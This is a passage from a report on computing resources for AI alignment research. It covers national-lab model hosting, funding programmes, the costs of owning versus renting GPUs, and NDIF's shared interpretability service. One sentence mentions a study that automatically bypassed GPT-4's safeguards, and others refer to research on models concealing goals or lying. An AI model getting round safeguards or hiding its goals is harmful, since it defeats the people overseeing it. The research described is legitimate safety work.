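The same secure buildings can hold a company's closed model. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips (OpenAI, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Joshua Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Vox, 2026).

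By August 2025 Venado was running o3 on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The users are researchers at the three nuclear-security laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, who study subjects such as how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Keating writes that, by all accounts, they type questions at their desks much as the public does with ChatGPT, so they have black-box access.

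There is no public evidence that an academic has studied the model's internals at Los Alamos. The announcements by OpenAI, the laboratory and NNSA (2025), which oversees the nuclear laboratories, mention no university users and no experiments on activations or weights. Classified work could have gone unreported. The closest published activity is a set of evaluations that OpenAI developed with Los Alamos to study how scientists can safely use AI systems in biology laboratories. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes these as measuring how models affect what people do, which would not require access to the internals.

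Still, the case shows that a leading company will put its weights on a government machine if it trusts the security and wants the customer. The contract determines whether anyone there may examine the model's internals, but OpenAI and the laboratory have not published its terms. An academic programme would need its agreement to include, from the start, the right to record activations and intervene on the model.

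A laboratory can also withdraw a machine from open science quickly, as Los Alamos did with Venado. The machine initially served a wide range of research, and its move to the classified network cut off several ongoing projects, though Los Alamos had always planned the move. When Keating wrote, the laboratory expected to open two new machines in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. An academic project could more plausibly use the second, if a company agreed to place a model there.

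### What the Genesis Mission changes for universities

The Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy launched in late 2025, uses the national laboratories' computers and data, together with AI, to speed up science. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It gives university researchers another source of funded projects with the laboratories. Applications for the first awards came from all 50 states, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports that the first year's total had reached 297 projects by October 2026. A new graduate fellowship will also place students at national laboratories and companies.

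Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have also pledged support to a consortium that will work on challenges already identified. The $2.4 billion total is more than seven times the $320 million that Keating gives as the mission's initial funding, but much of it consists of the companies' own products. Its real value therefore depends on how the companies priced those products and how much of the support researchers can use.

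The mission's purpose poses a difficulty for alignment researchers because its awards are for work that uses AI to advance energy, discovery science and national security. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that Genesis is a way to focus scattered resources on one strategic objective. A group that explains how a protein or materials model reaches its predictions could fit in easily, but one that tests whether a chatbot conceals its goals would have to justify its work on security grounds.

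Taufer and colleagues similarly distinguished in 2025 between NAIRR, which they saw as serving researchers broadly, and an earlier Energy Department proposal built around the department's own scientific and security problems. They wanted Congress to fund both. Some researchers now worry that Genesis is growing at the expense of other science. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, some university groups could gain a Genesis project but lose an ordinary grant.

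### Would a CERN for AI do better?

National laboratories follow their own government's priorities, so some researchers and policy groups have proposed an international laboratory. Their usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European countries founded in 1954. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and visiting physicists run experiments there while keeping their university posts. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI equivalent in 2017. Later proposals differ on whether the laboratory should build advanced models or only study their safety.

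The best argument for such a laboratory is access to model weights, more than access to computers. A company will not send its weights to a hundred universities, but it might send them to one guarded site where academics come to work, just as OpenAI sent weights to the weapons laboratories. Several governments acting together could press for white-box access more effectively than any professor could. They could also protect researchers' computing time by treaty, so that no single country could take over the machines as Los Alamos did with Venado. Other countries would have more reason to trust a safety finding from a joint laboratory than one from the developer or its home government.

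The cost depends mainly on whether the work includes training models. Taufer and colleagues cite reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to develop. Studying a finished model is far cheaper. Even a closed model several times larger than Llama 3.1 405B would take up a small part of a machine like Isambard-AI.

Secrecy is a harder problem. CERN can publish everything because its collision data doesn't need protecting from theft. A laboratory that hosted closed models would have to control what visitors took out, and companies would want to check papers for leaks before publication, which could give them a say over unwelcome findings. Governments that regard AI as a strategic asset might also refuse to admit researchers from rival countries. A laboratory shared by a few allies therefore looks much more achievable than one that includes both the United States and China.

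The other common objection is that a laboratory would take too long to build. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. The head of high-performance computing at Los Alamos told Keating that a supercomputer there now lasts three to five years. A laboratory that took ten years to open would have been designed for models nobody used any more. But the collider needed stronger superconducting magnets than any earlier accelerator had used, while an AI laboratory could start with ordinary GPUs in an existing secure building, much as NAIRR began with borrowed machines. Negotiations with the companies would probably take longer than the installation, and they would have to cover future models too, or the laboratory would soon be studying systems their developers had already replaced.

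## When does it pay to own a cluster rather than hand out cloud credits?

Owning a cluster pays when researchers keep it busy for most of the year and enough groups share it to justify permanent staff. Cloud credits make more sense for short studies, for projects that need different kinds of hardware, and for work that cannot wait for hardware to be delivered. On the assumptions below, an eight-GPU server would have to run about 63% of the time to cost less than renting at $3 per GPU hour, and few research groups could keep it that busy alone.

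Institutions share the cost in three main ways. A university can own the machines and run them as a core facility. Research groups or whole universities can pool their money to buy a cluster. A funder can pay for everyone in a field, either by running a cluster or by giving researchers cloud credits.

### Core facilities and community clusters

Core facilities usually recover part of their costs through fees. When an American university charges these fees to federal grants, it must charge other users the same rates, and those rates may recover no more than the facility's costs.

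The University of Utah's Center for High Performance Computing serves at least 900 of the university's 1,100 lead researchers, along with groups from five other institutions in the state. According to the SCI Institute's *U Supercharges AI Computing Power with New GPUs*, the center bought ten servers with 80 GPUs for $2.15 million. Staff can set some of the servers aside for confidential patient data and split others among several small projects. The university's AI initiative paid for the machines, so user fees did not have to cover the purchase.

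Research groups at Purdue University buy shares in what the university calls community clusters. *Community Clusters*, from Purdue's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing (RCAC), describes how the center has pooled the groups' money since 2006 to get better prices from vendors. A professor buys a share of a new cluster, and the lab gets ready access to that much capacity. When the lab leaves its share idle, other groups can use it for "standby" jobs, which may be interrupted and have to wait for free machines again. Each cluster lasts five or six years, and RCAC provides power, cooling and support at no extra charge.

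Purdue RCAC sells AI capacity on Gautschi, one of its newer clusters, in packages of five GPU-years, such as one GPU for five years. That is 43,800 GPU hours, or 172 times what the model-organism study used. A job can also spread over more GPUs at the same priority, which suits a lab that needs eight GPUs for a week and then none for a month. On the older Gilbreth cluster, groups can pay once for five years or subscribe annually, which is easier to fit into a short grant.

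Because the university pays for staff and buildings, a share of a cluster can look cheaper to a professor than renting, even when the full cost is higher. A pure buy-in scheme also doesn't help a new professor with no equipment money. University of Arizona's *HPC Buy-In Opportunity* describes a compromise in which everyone on campus gets a free standard allocation, and groups with money can add their own nodes to the central purchase. But Arizona's new cluster has only two eight-GPU servers of its own, so the free share of GPU time cannot be large.

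Rising prices make free capacity harder to provide. ICER, the research computing centre at Michigan State University, reported in 2026 that GPU prices had risen two- to threefold in a year and ordinary processor prices four- to fivefold. It still plans to buy a cluster this year, but a smaller one than before, with hardware only for specific initiatives and groups that buy in.

### Consortia in New York and California

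Empire AI lets ten New York institutions share a cluster, as Purdue's scheme does for labs. Its members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University, the two big public university systems and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. According to RPI's *EmpireAI Supercomputer*, the original plan combined up to $275 million from the state with more than $125 million from other sources. In 2025 the governor proposed another $90 million, which Empire AI said would bring in $50 million from new members and $25 million over ten years from the State University of New York for running costs. The total is now more than $500 million. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a report for the consortium's supporters, puts spending on construction and equipment at $196 million through 2027.

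The first machine, Alpha, was a gift from the Simons Foundation and began operating in October 2024. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and was fully online by August 2026, with more than 300 projects waiting to use it (UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026)). The governor broke ground on a permanent centre in Buffalo on November 19, 2026, and the consortium expects to finish it by the end of 2027.

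Beta has 288 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. If it ran continuously and 300 projects shared it equally, each would get about 8,400 GPU hours a year. That is ample for experiments on small models, but it would keep Llama 3.1 405B loaded for only about a month. HR&A Advisors sort Alpha's first 139 projects into manufacturing and clean technology, life sciences, and technology and digital media, with no separate count for AI safety. Only researchers at member institutions can apply, which excludes independent safety organisations.

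California has passed a law calling for a public computing cluster but does not have one yet. Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, calls for a resource named CalCompute. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack specifies a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", along with people to maintain it and train its users. The state left CalCompute out of its budget during a review in May 2026. An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and Empire AI, and its report is due by January 1, 2027.

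CalCompute is unfunded but could still matter to alignment researchers. In November 2026 the agency recommended a publicly owned system that would let independent researchers test advanced models and evaluate safety measures, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. The income would depend on how much verification developers buy, which may be too uncertain to support a permanent staff. *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some California colleges are setting up their own data centres while continuing to work with commercial providers.

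### A cluster for AI safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs a cluster for a single field. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100 GPUs, free to machine learning safety researchers, and a dedicated support team. Running continuously, the cluster could deliver 2.2 million GPU hours a year, more than a quarter of what UKRI offered in its whole open access call.

Applicants to CAIS do not have to present alignment work as something else, as many would when applying to a general science programme. The cluster has supported a study that automatically bypassed the safeguards on GPT-4 and other systems, and another that detected a model's lies by asking it unrelated follow-up questions. Several of the papers it supported came from David Bau's group, including one co-written by Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, whose team later described the National Deep Inference Fabric.

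However, access has narrowed, and in September 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The cluster's A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, are also ageing. They remain useful for small models, but a funder that wants its cluster to keep up with the largest open models must replace the GPUs every few years.

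### What the cost studies found

Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, set out formulas for comparing an owned cluster with a rented one over the same number of years:

- Cost of owning = purchase price + maintenance + system administrators' pay and benefits + power + space
- Cost of power = energy the computers use per day × power usage effectiveness × price per kilowatt-hour × 365.25 × number of years
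- Cost of renting = hours used × hourly price
- Ratio = cost of renting ÷ cost of owning

Power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so it accounts for cooling. A ratio above 1 means that owning is cheaper.

A 2018 study used this approach and found that one university would have paid about three times as much to outsource its computing as it paid to run its own supercomputer. Most of the cost of owning a machine is the same however much it is used, so renting would have been cheaper only if researchers had used the supercomputer less than about a third as much as they did.

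The other well-known figure is for XSEDE, the national service that gave American academics computing time, support and training until ACCESS replaced it in 2022. Researchers estimated that its services in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 would have cost between two and three times what the government paid if bought at market prices. This estimate covers support and management services, so it is better evidence for employing specialists at universities than for buying GPUs.

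The people who produced these figures have a stake in them. Among Snapp-Childs and colleagues, John Towns held the NSF awards for XSEDE, Winona Snapp-Childs led a subcontract under them, and Preston Smith directs Purdue RCAC. Craig Stewart and David Hancock also worked on the 2018 study. Their involvement gave them access to detailed cost records, but an outside check would be useful.

The 2018 result is also old. Snapp-Childs and colleagues write that it "holds today" but present no new data, and the GPU market has changed a great deal since. Their rental formula uses Amazon's prices, while specialist GPU companies often charge less. They also compare ownership with reserved machines, which stay available throughout the rental period. "Spot" machines are much cheaper, but the provider can take them back at short notice. Reserved prices are the fairer comparison for a cluster that many departments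 use around the clock, but the spot price may be more relevant for much small-scale interpretability work, because a half-hour fine-tune can start again after an interruption.

### When an eight-GPU server breaks even

The two costs are equal when the owner uses the server for this fraction of the year:

Break-even use = annual cost of owning ÷ (8 × 8,760 × hourly rental price per GPU)

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so eight GPUs can supply at most 70,080 GPU hours.

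Utah paid a discounted $215,000 per server. Given the price rises that ICER describes, a buyer today might well pay twice that, so the base case uses $430,000, or $86,000 a year over five years. Annual maintenance at 5% of the purchase price adds $21,500. Power costs about $10,500 a year, assuming the server draws 8 kilowatts on average, cooling adds a quarter to that, and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Space adds perhaps $5,000 a year.

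Staff are the remaining cost. Snapp-Childs and colleagues put an entry-level specialist at about $100,000 a year with benefits. If one person looks after ten servers, each server's share is $10,000, which brings the total to $133,000 a year.

Rental prices vary widely between providers, so the $3 per GPU hour used here is an assumption. Readers with a real quote can compare it with the last column of the table, which gives the rental price at which owning and renting cost the same if the server is busy 70% of the time.

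| Case | Annual cost of owning | Break-even use at $3 | Break-even rental price at 70% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $133,000 | 63% | $2.71 |
| Utah's discounted price | $79,250 | 38% | $1.62 |
| One server with half a specialist's time | $173,000 | 82% | $3.53 |
| Server replaced after three years | $190,333 | 91% | $3.88 |
| Half a specialist and three-year life | $230,333 | Over 100% | $4.70 |

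Staff costs are a reason to share hardware, because even a lab with one server needs someone to install updates and fix faults. If this takes half of a specialist's time, the server has to be busy 82% of the year to pay for itself. Many labs give the job to a doctoral student instead, which keeps the cost out of the budget but takes time from the student's research.

Obsolescence can raise the threshold even if the server keeps working. When faster chips appear, the rental price of older ones tends to fall, but the owner has already paid the full price. If the rental price of equivalent GPUs averaged $2 over the five years, the base-case server would have to be busy 95% of the time to break even. Scarcity lowers the threshold, because someone who bought before prices doubled now has a cheap machine, while a group that rents would have to pay more.

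The example leaves out fast links between servers and large shared storage. Empire AI's Beta cost about $139,000 per GPU as a complete system, five times the per-GPU price of Utah's servers. The comparison is rough because Beta's chips may well be newer and faster, but a funder planning a cluster should start from the price of the whole system.

Renting the 254 GPU hours used in the model-organism study would cost $762 at $3 per GPU hour. In the base case, a server would have to run about 175 studies of that size every year to break even. Few single groups could produce that many, but a university department or the users of a field-wide cluster might.

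### Credits for alignment research

The Alignment Project is an example of funding through grants and credits in this field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. In February 2026, AISI awarded the first 60 grants and announced that total funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK AI Security Institute, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

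The money comes from a coalition of 16 members. The public members are AISI, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, UKRI and ARIA (a British agency for high-risk research). The technology companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which could have influence because they supply models that grantees may study. The others are the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

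More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants refined their plans and budgets with AISI staff before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final selection. About one application in thirteen succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million divided among 60 projects would be an average of £450,000 each.

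Successful teams could also receive credits for cloud computing and commercial models. At the launch, DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available, and Amazon's cloud business was among the founding partners. AISI can also assign an alignment expert to discuss a project with its team throughout. This provides some of the human help that credits don't, but the expert advises on research, so a team would still need someone to keep its computing jobs running.

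The projects AISI describes have very different needs. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are using incentive theory to study how to control AI systems, which may take little computing. A Stanford team wants to test a more predictable training method "at meaningful scale", which could take a lot. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system meant to be safe by design. Money and credits let each team buy what it needs, whereas a cluster would have suited some teams far better than others.

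Continuity has been weaker. In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though AISI still expected to run other academic grants. A group that had planned its next project around the second round would have needed another source of support.

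### What credits can and cannot buy

A group that has cloud credits can often start within days, while the SCI Institute gives six months as the typical wait for GPUs like Utah's. Getting the credits can still be slow. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to first grants. NAIRR answers start-up requests within two weeks, so a small group may get public computing time sooner than credits from a large grant programme.

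Credits also offer more choice. A team can rent one GPU for a month and sixteen for a weekend, or pay to use commercial models. Snapp-Childs and colleagues, who argue for ownership, list several situations in which the cloud is a good choice, including bursts of demand, regulated data, unusual hardware needs, and institutions too small to hire and keep their own staff. Alignment groups often have bursts of demand and few staff.

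Cloud credits tend to expire after a fixed period, so they suit a planned series of training runs better than exploratory work. Public computing time has the same problem. On its three-month, 10,000-hour route, UKRI does not let projects postpone their start after the award and grants extensions only in exceptional cases. A share of a Purdue cluster lasts for years, so a lab that owns one can return to an old experiment when a reviewer asks for another test.

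Credits also don't create a permanent staff. Snapp-Childs and colleagues argue that moving to the cloud can hide costs, because researchers without the right training take over the work of computing specialists. A doctoral student may spend weeks learning to split a model across machines and then graduate, leaving the next student to start again. A grant like the Alignment Project's can pay an engineer for a few years, but it cannot replace the permanent staff of a core facility or national laboratory.

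Suppose the Alignment Project had £5 million in cash to spend on computing, or about $6.5 million at $1.30 to the pound. At $3 per GPU hour, it could rent roughly 2.2 million GPU hours. On the base-case figures, the same money would almost pay for ten servers for five years, which could supply up to 3.5 million GPU hours. But the 60 projects would have to share 80 GPUs and a single specialist, and would get at most 700,000 GPU hours in the first year. If they rented, they could use all 2.2 million hours that year, while the models they wanted to study were still current.

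A funder may not be able to choose between owning a cluster and handing out credits, because a cloud company that donates credits might never offer the same amount in cash. Credits can cost the company much less than their face value, especially if it has spare machines. Donated credits are therefore worth taking even when owning would be cheaper. Relying on them for a service that many groups need every day would be riskier, since a donor can pause its offer, as several did with NAIRR.

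Ownership looks best for a large model that has to stay loaded all year. Renting two eight-GPU servers for Llama 3.1 405B at $3 per GPU hour would cost about $420,000 a year, compared with $266,000 a year to own them in the base case. One group would rarely have enough experiments to justify either expense, but many groups could share the loaded model.

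## How can many researchers experiment on one running model?

One loaded copy of a large model can serve many researchers if each sends it a short experiment, receives the results and leaves the model unchanged. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States works this way. It gives researchers free access to the internals of open-weight models that most universities could not run. In its developers' tests, NDIF saved time because users did not have to load the model, although each run took slightly longer than on a private copy. A German university has since set up its own version on eight GPUs.

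### Why private copies waste time and memory

Most supercomputers, including those at the national laboratories, run jobs in batches. ACCESS's *Delta GPU*, a guide to a machine at the University of Illinois, lists queues that limit how many nodes a job may use and how long it may run. When a job starts, the program loads the model's weights into GPU memory, runs the experiment and stops. The next experiment must wait in the queue and load the weights again.

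Interpretability researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. They could keep their GPUs between experiments to avoid the queue, but the GPUs would be idle during that time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed one standard experiment on a private copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, and it took two seconds. A researcher who ran one every five minutes would use the GPUs for less than 1% of the time they held them.

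Private copies also multiply the memory needed. Ten groups that each load their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B need at least 110 GPUs with 80 GB each, or 11 if they share one copy. David Bau, who directs NDIF, puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) argues that above that size, the hardware and engineering required put research out of reach even when anyone can download the weights.

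Commercial chatbot services load a model once and share it among many customers, and some research institutions do the same. The Vector Institute in Toronto keeps several models permanently online so that its researchers don't have to start their own jobs or worry about time limits. But the usual software for sharing a model gives users only black-box access. NDIF's developers had to find a way for one user to change the model's computation without changing it for everyone else.

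### What NDIF offers and to whom

In 2024 NSF awarded Northeastern University in Boston $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes a computing service combined with workshops for students and researchers across the country. NDIF's listed team includes five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager, so it has technical staff that most research groups lack.

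The computers belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, and NSF funds them separately. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* named DeltaAI as the planned host, but NDIF's *The Fabric* now names Delta, a different machine at the same centre, and mentions its H200 and A40 GPUs.

Memory may be one reason for the change. NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network* lists four GPUs per node with 96 GB each, so Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up 810 GB, would need at least three nodes. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight nodes with eight H200s each. An H200 has 141 GB, so one of these nodes can hold the model with about 300 GB free.

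NDIF is open to researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They create an account and register for a free key, which is much easier than writing the three-page proposal for a standard NAIRR request. Users write their experiments in NNsight, an open-source Python library that anyone in the world can run on their own hardware. People who do not write code can run some experiments through a web application called Workbench.

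According to NDIF's *Get Started*, the service hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 along with DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also have other models deployed on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

All the models named on these pages date from 2025 or earlier. Jetstream, an NSF-funded research cloud that also runs shared models, updates its list more often. According to its *Inference Service Overview*, Jetstream removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and added three newer models between August and October. Older models are still useful for research because a second group can repeat an experiment on exactly the same weights. To test whether a finding holds for this year's models, a group would have to request one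 on demand, and large models compete for the same GPU memory.

### How code becomes an intervention graph

An NNsight user opens a block of Python code, names a model and a prompt, and writes instructions in PyTorch, which most researchers use to build neural networks. In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published in 2024, NNsight records these instructions instead of running them immediately. The record, called an intervention graph, maps which operation uses which value. NNsight can save the graph as a text file, send it to the server, or run it on the user's own machine.

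The user's computer downloads only an outline of the model, which gives the size and type of every set of numbers but not the weights themselves. Before sending anything, NNsight can use this outline to catch many mistakes, such as an attempt to insert 4,000 numbers where the model takes 4,096.

The mathematics starts from the fact that a model's own computation is a graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write it as C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values, such as activations, and A is the set of operations, such as layers. The edges, E, connect each value to the operations that use it and each operation to the value it produces. A user's edit is a small graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of edges join it to the model:

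- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the user's operations.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry values from the user's graph back into the model's operations.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle, so an edit cannot depend on its own result. If a getter carries the model's value v into the user's operation a′, and a setter carries the user's value v′ into the model's operation a, there must be no path from a to v or from v′ to a′.

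A user cannot read layer 20 and write the result into layer 5 during the same run, because the value at layer 20 depends on what happened at layer 5. The user can instead run the model twice, saving layer 20 the first time and inserting it into layer 5 the second time. NNsight can send both runs as one request, so the saved value stays on the server between them. A user can edit layer 5 and record layer 20 in a single run, because layer 5 runs before layer 20.

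### From "truth" to "lie", step by step

The three-neuron experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows how the parts fit together:

1. The user enters the prompt "The truth is the" and adds an instruction to run the experiment remotely.
2. The model processes the prompt as usual until it reaches layer 16 (the seventeenth of 32, because the count starts at zero). A getter reads the values of that layer's 14,336 neurons just before the layer combines them.
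3. The user's graph sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last word of the prompt. The other neurons keep their values.
4. A setter puts the altered values back, and the model continues through its remaining 15 layers.
5. A second getter reads the model's final output, which is a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The user has marked this output to be saved.
6. The server returns the scores. The user's computer picks the highest one for the next token and converts it to text, which is now "lie" instead of "truth".

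The edit takes three lines in NNsight and six with PyTorch's own tools, a minor difference on a laptop. NNsight's bigger advantage is that the same three lines also work when the model is on a supercomputer in another state.

The server returns only the values that the user marks for saving. In this example, the output has about 128,000 scores for each of roughly five tokens, or 1.3 MB at two bytes per score. If the user had put the step that picks the highest score inside the block, the server would have returned a single number. With thousands of prompts, that change can cut the download from half an hour to seconds.

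The design also lets users compute gradients and do some training. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for remotely training a probe on the 405-billion-parameter model and a small set of added weights on a 70-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning all the weights of the largest model would be harder to support, since it would take far more memory and produce a changed model that other users would not want.

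When a model is too big for one GPU, NDIF splits the weights across several GPUs and sends the whole intervention graph to each of them. Wherever the user reads or changes a value, the server gathers the pieces of that value from the GPUs, applies the edit and splits the result again. The user doesn't have to write code for this.

### Keeping users apart

Co-tenancy means several users' experiments run on the same loaded model without affecting one another. In the 2024 design, each edit applies only to the numbers passing through the model during that user's run. NNsight attaches the edit at the start of the run and removes it at the end, so the next user gets the original model. Users can work with a copy of the weights but cannot access the originals. They need the model owner's permission on Hugging Face, the website that distributes most open-weight models, because NNsight fetches the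 model's outline from there.

The graph format also adds some protection, because an intervention graph made up of known operations is easier to check than arbitrary code. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for similar experiments, lets researchers run any code they like alongside the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider that unsafe when users share a model, and every Garçon user has to load a separate copy.

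In 2024, NDIF ran its users' requests one at a time, each waiting until the one before it had finished. To test this, the developers simulated between 1 and 100 people sending short prompts to Llama-3.1-8B on one 48 GB GPU and saving the output of a random layer. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. Such delays are acceptable when every request takes a fraction of a second. But a user who trained a probe for an hour could presumably hold up everyone else, so a busy service would need limits on long requests.

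The developers planned to process several users' prompts as one batch so that users would no longer have to take turns. Each user's code would have access only to that user's rows of the batch.

### What later versions changed

NNsight no longer works quite as the paper describes. In version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, the user's code runs alongside the model. When the model reaches a layer that the code mentions, the code can read or replace the actual values before the model continues, according to the library's package page.

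The rule against cycles still applies in a simpler form, which is that users have to write their instructions in the order the model carries them out. Once the code has read layer 20, it can't change layer 5, because the model has already run that layer.

Ordinary Python code is easier to write than code that NNsight must first turn into a graph. But it is closer to the unrestricted code that made Garçon unsafe to share, so the server now needs other ways to restrict what users do. The contents page of a January 2026 revision of NNsight's manual lists a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote runs, which suggests that NDIF limits the Python modules an experiment may use. A whitelist can work well, but it needs more upkeep than a fixed list of mathematical operations, because a permitted module may do something its reviewers did not expect. The safety argument in the 2024 paper therefore does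 not fully apply to today's service.

The library can now process several prompts in one pass and give each block of code access only to its own rows. True simultaneous sharing requires this technique. NDIF says its users share preloaded models "simultaneously", which could mean that they share a single pass or that they take turns too short to notice.

### Is a shared model faster than a private copy?

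Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with private copies of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Both ran on the same type of machine, with four H100 GPUs. The test was activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. Copying the right activation from a sentence about the Colosseum into one about the Louvre, for example, makes Llama-3.1-8B place the Louvre in Rome. If the answer changes like this, the copied activation probably carried the information about the city.

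The table gives measured times in seconds for a batch of 32 examples. The last column is calculated from these times, assuming each user sets up the model once and then runs the test repeatedly.

| Parameters | Loading a private copy | Each run, private copy | Setting up on NDIF | Each run, NDIF | Private copy is ahead from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1st run |
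| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2nd run |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 5th run |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11th run |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 29th run |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 28th run |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote runs are faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more when loading time is included. The runs themselves were 0.3 to 0.9 seconds slower on NDIF at every size, mostly because the request and results had to travel over a network. On these figures, using NDIF saves a researcher about 22 seconds on a single test of the 66-billion-parameter model, but a hundred tests in a row would finish about a minute sooner on a private copy loaded only once.

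Llama 3.1 70B took longer to load, so NDIF's total time stayed lower for more runs. A private copy took 44 seconds to load and 2.0 seconds per run, while NDIF took 0.7 seconds to load and 2.4 seconds per run. The private copy would need 114 runs to match NDIF's total time.

These differences are small compared with the waits the test left out. One academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues waited two or three days for a GPU, so half a minute of loading would hardly matter. NDIF also has a queue, which grows when many people use the service. The test also didn't time models larger than 70 billion parameters, although the service is most valuable for models several times larger, which few groups could load privately.

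The software has also changed since then. In a newer test of tools that run on a researcher's own machines, *vLLM-Lens* extracted activations 10.6 times as fast as one version of NNsight, but the test did not cover remote runs. A lab that already has enough GPUs for its model and plans hundreds of runs will probably do better with a private copy. NDIF makes more sense for occasional experiments and for models too large for the lab's own hardware.

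### Why Petals is slower for interventions

Petals is an earlier way to share a large model without paying for a supercomputer. Volunteers each hold a few of the model's layers on their own computers, much as BitTorrent users each hold parts of a file. A prompt passes from one computer to the next until every layer has processed it.

When a user wants to change activations partway through the model, Petals has to send them to the user's computer, which edits them and sends them back before the next layer can start. An experiment that changes several layers repeats this transfer several times. NDIF avoids the transfers by running the edit where the model is. It can also calculate the final measurement there, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers, and return only that.

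Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two by setting up private versions of both on a server with one A6000 GPU and connecting to it over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. Ordinary runs took about the same time on each, but activation patching was much faster on NDIF.

Both systems ran on the same server, so the test fairly measured the overhead of moving activations. It did not include real volunteers, who may have slow home connections and can switch off their computers at any time, so Petals might do worse in practice. But nobody has to fund a central machine for Petals, and speed tests don't measure that advantage.

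### eDIF, the European replication

European researchers without an American collaborator cannot use NDIF's computers, but they can install its software on their own computers. A team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did so in 2025 as part of a master's programme, with advice from the NDIF team. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot that ran from May 12 to June 25.

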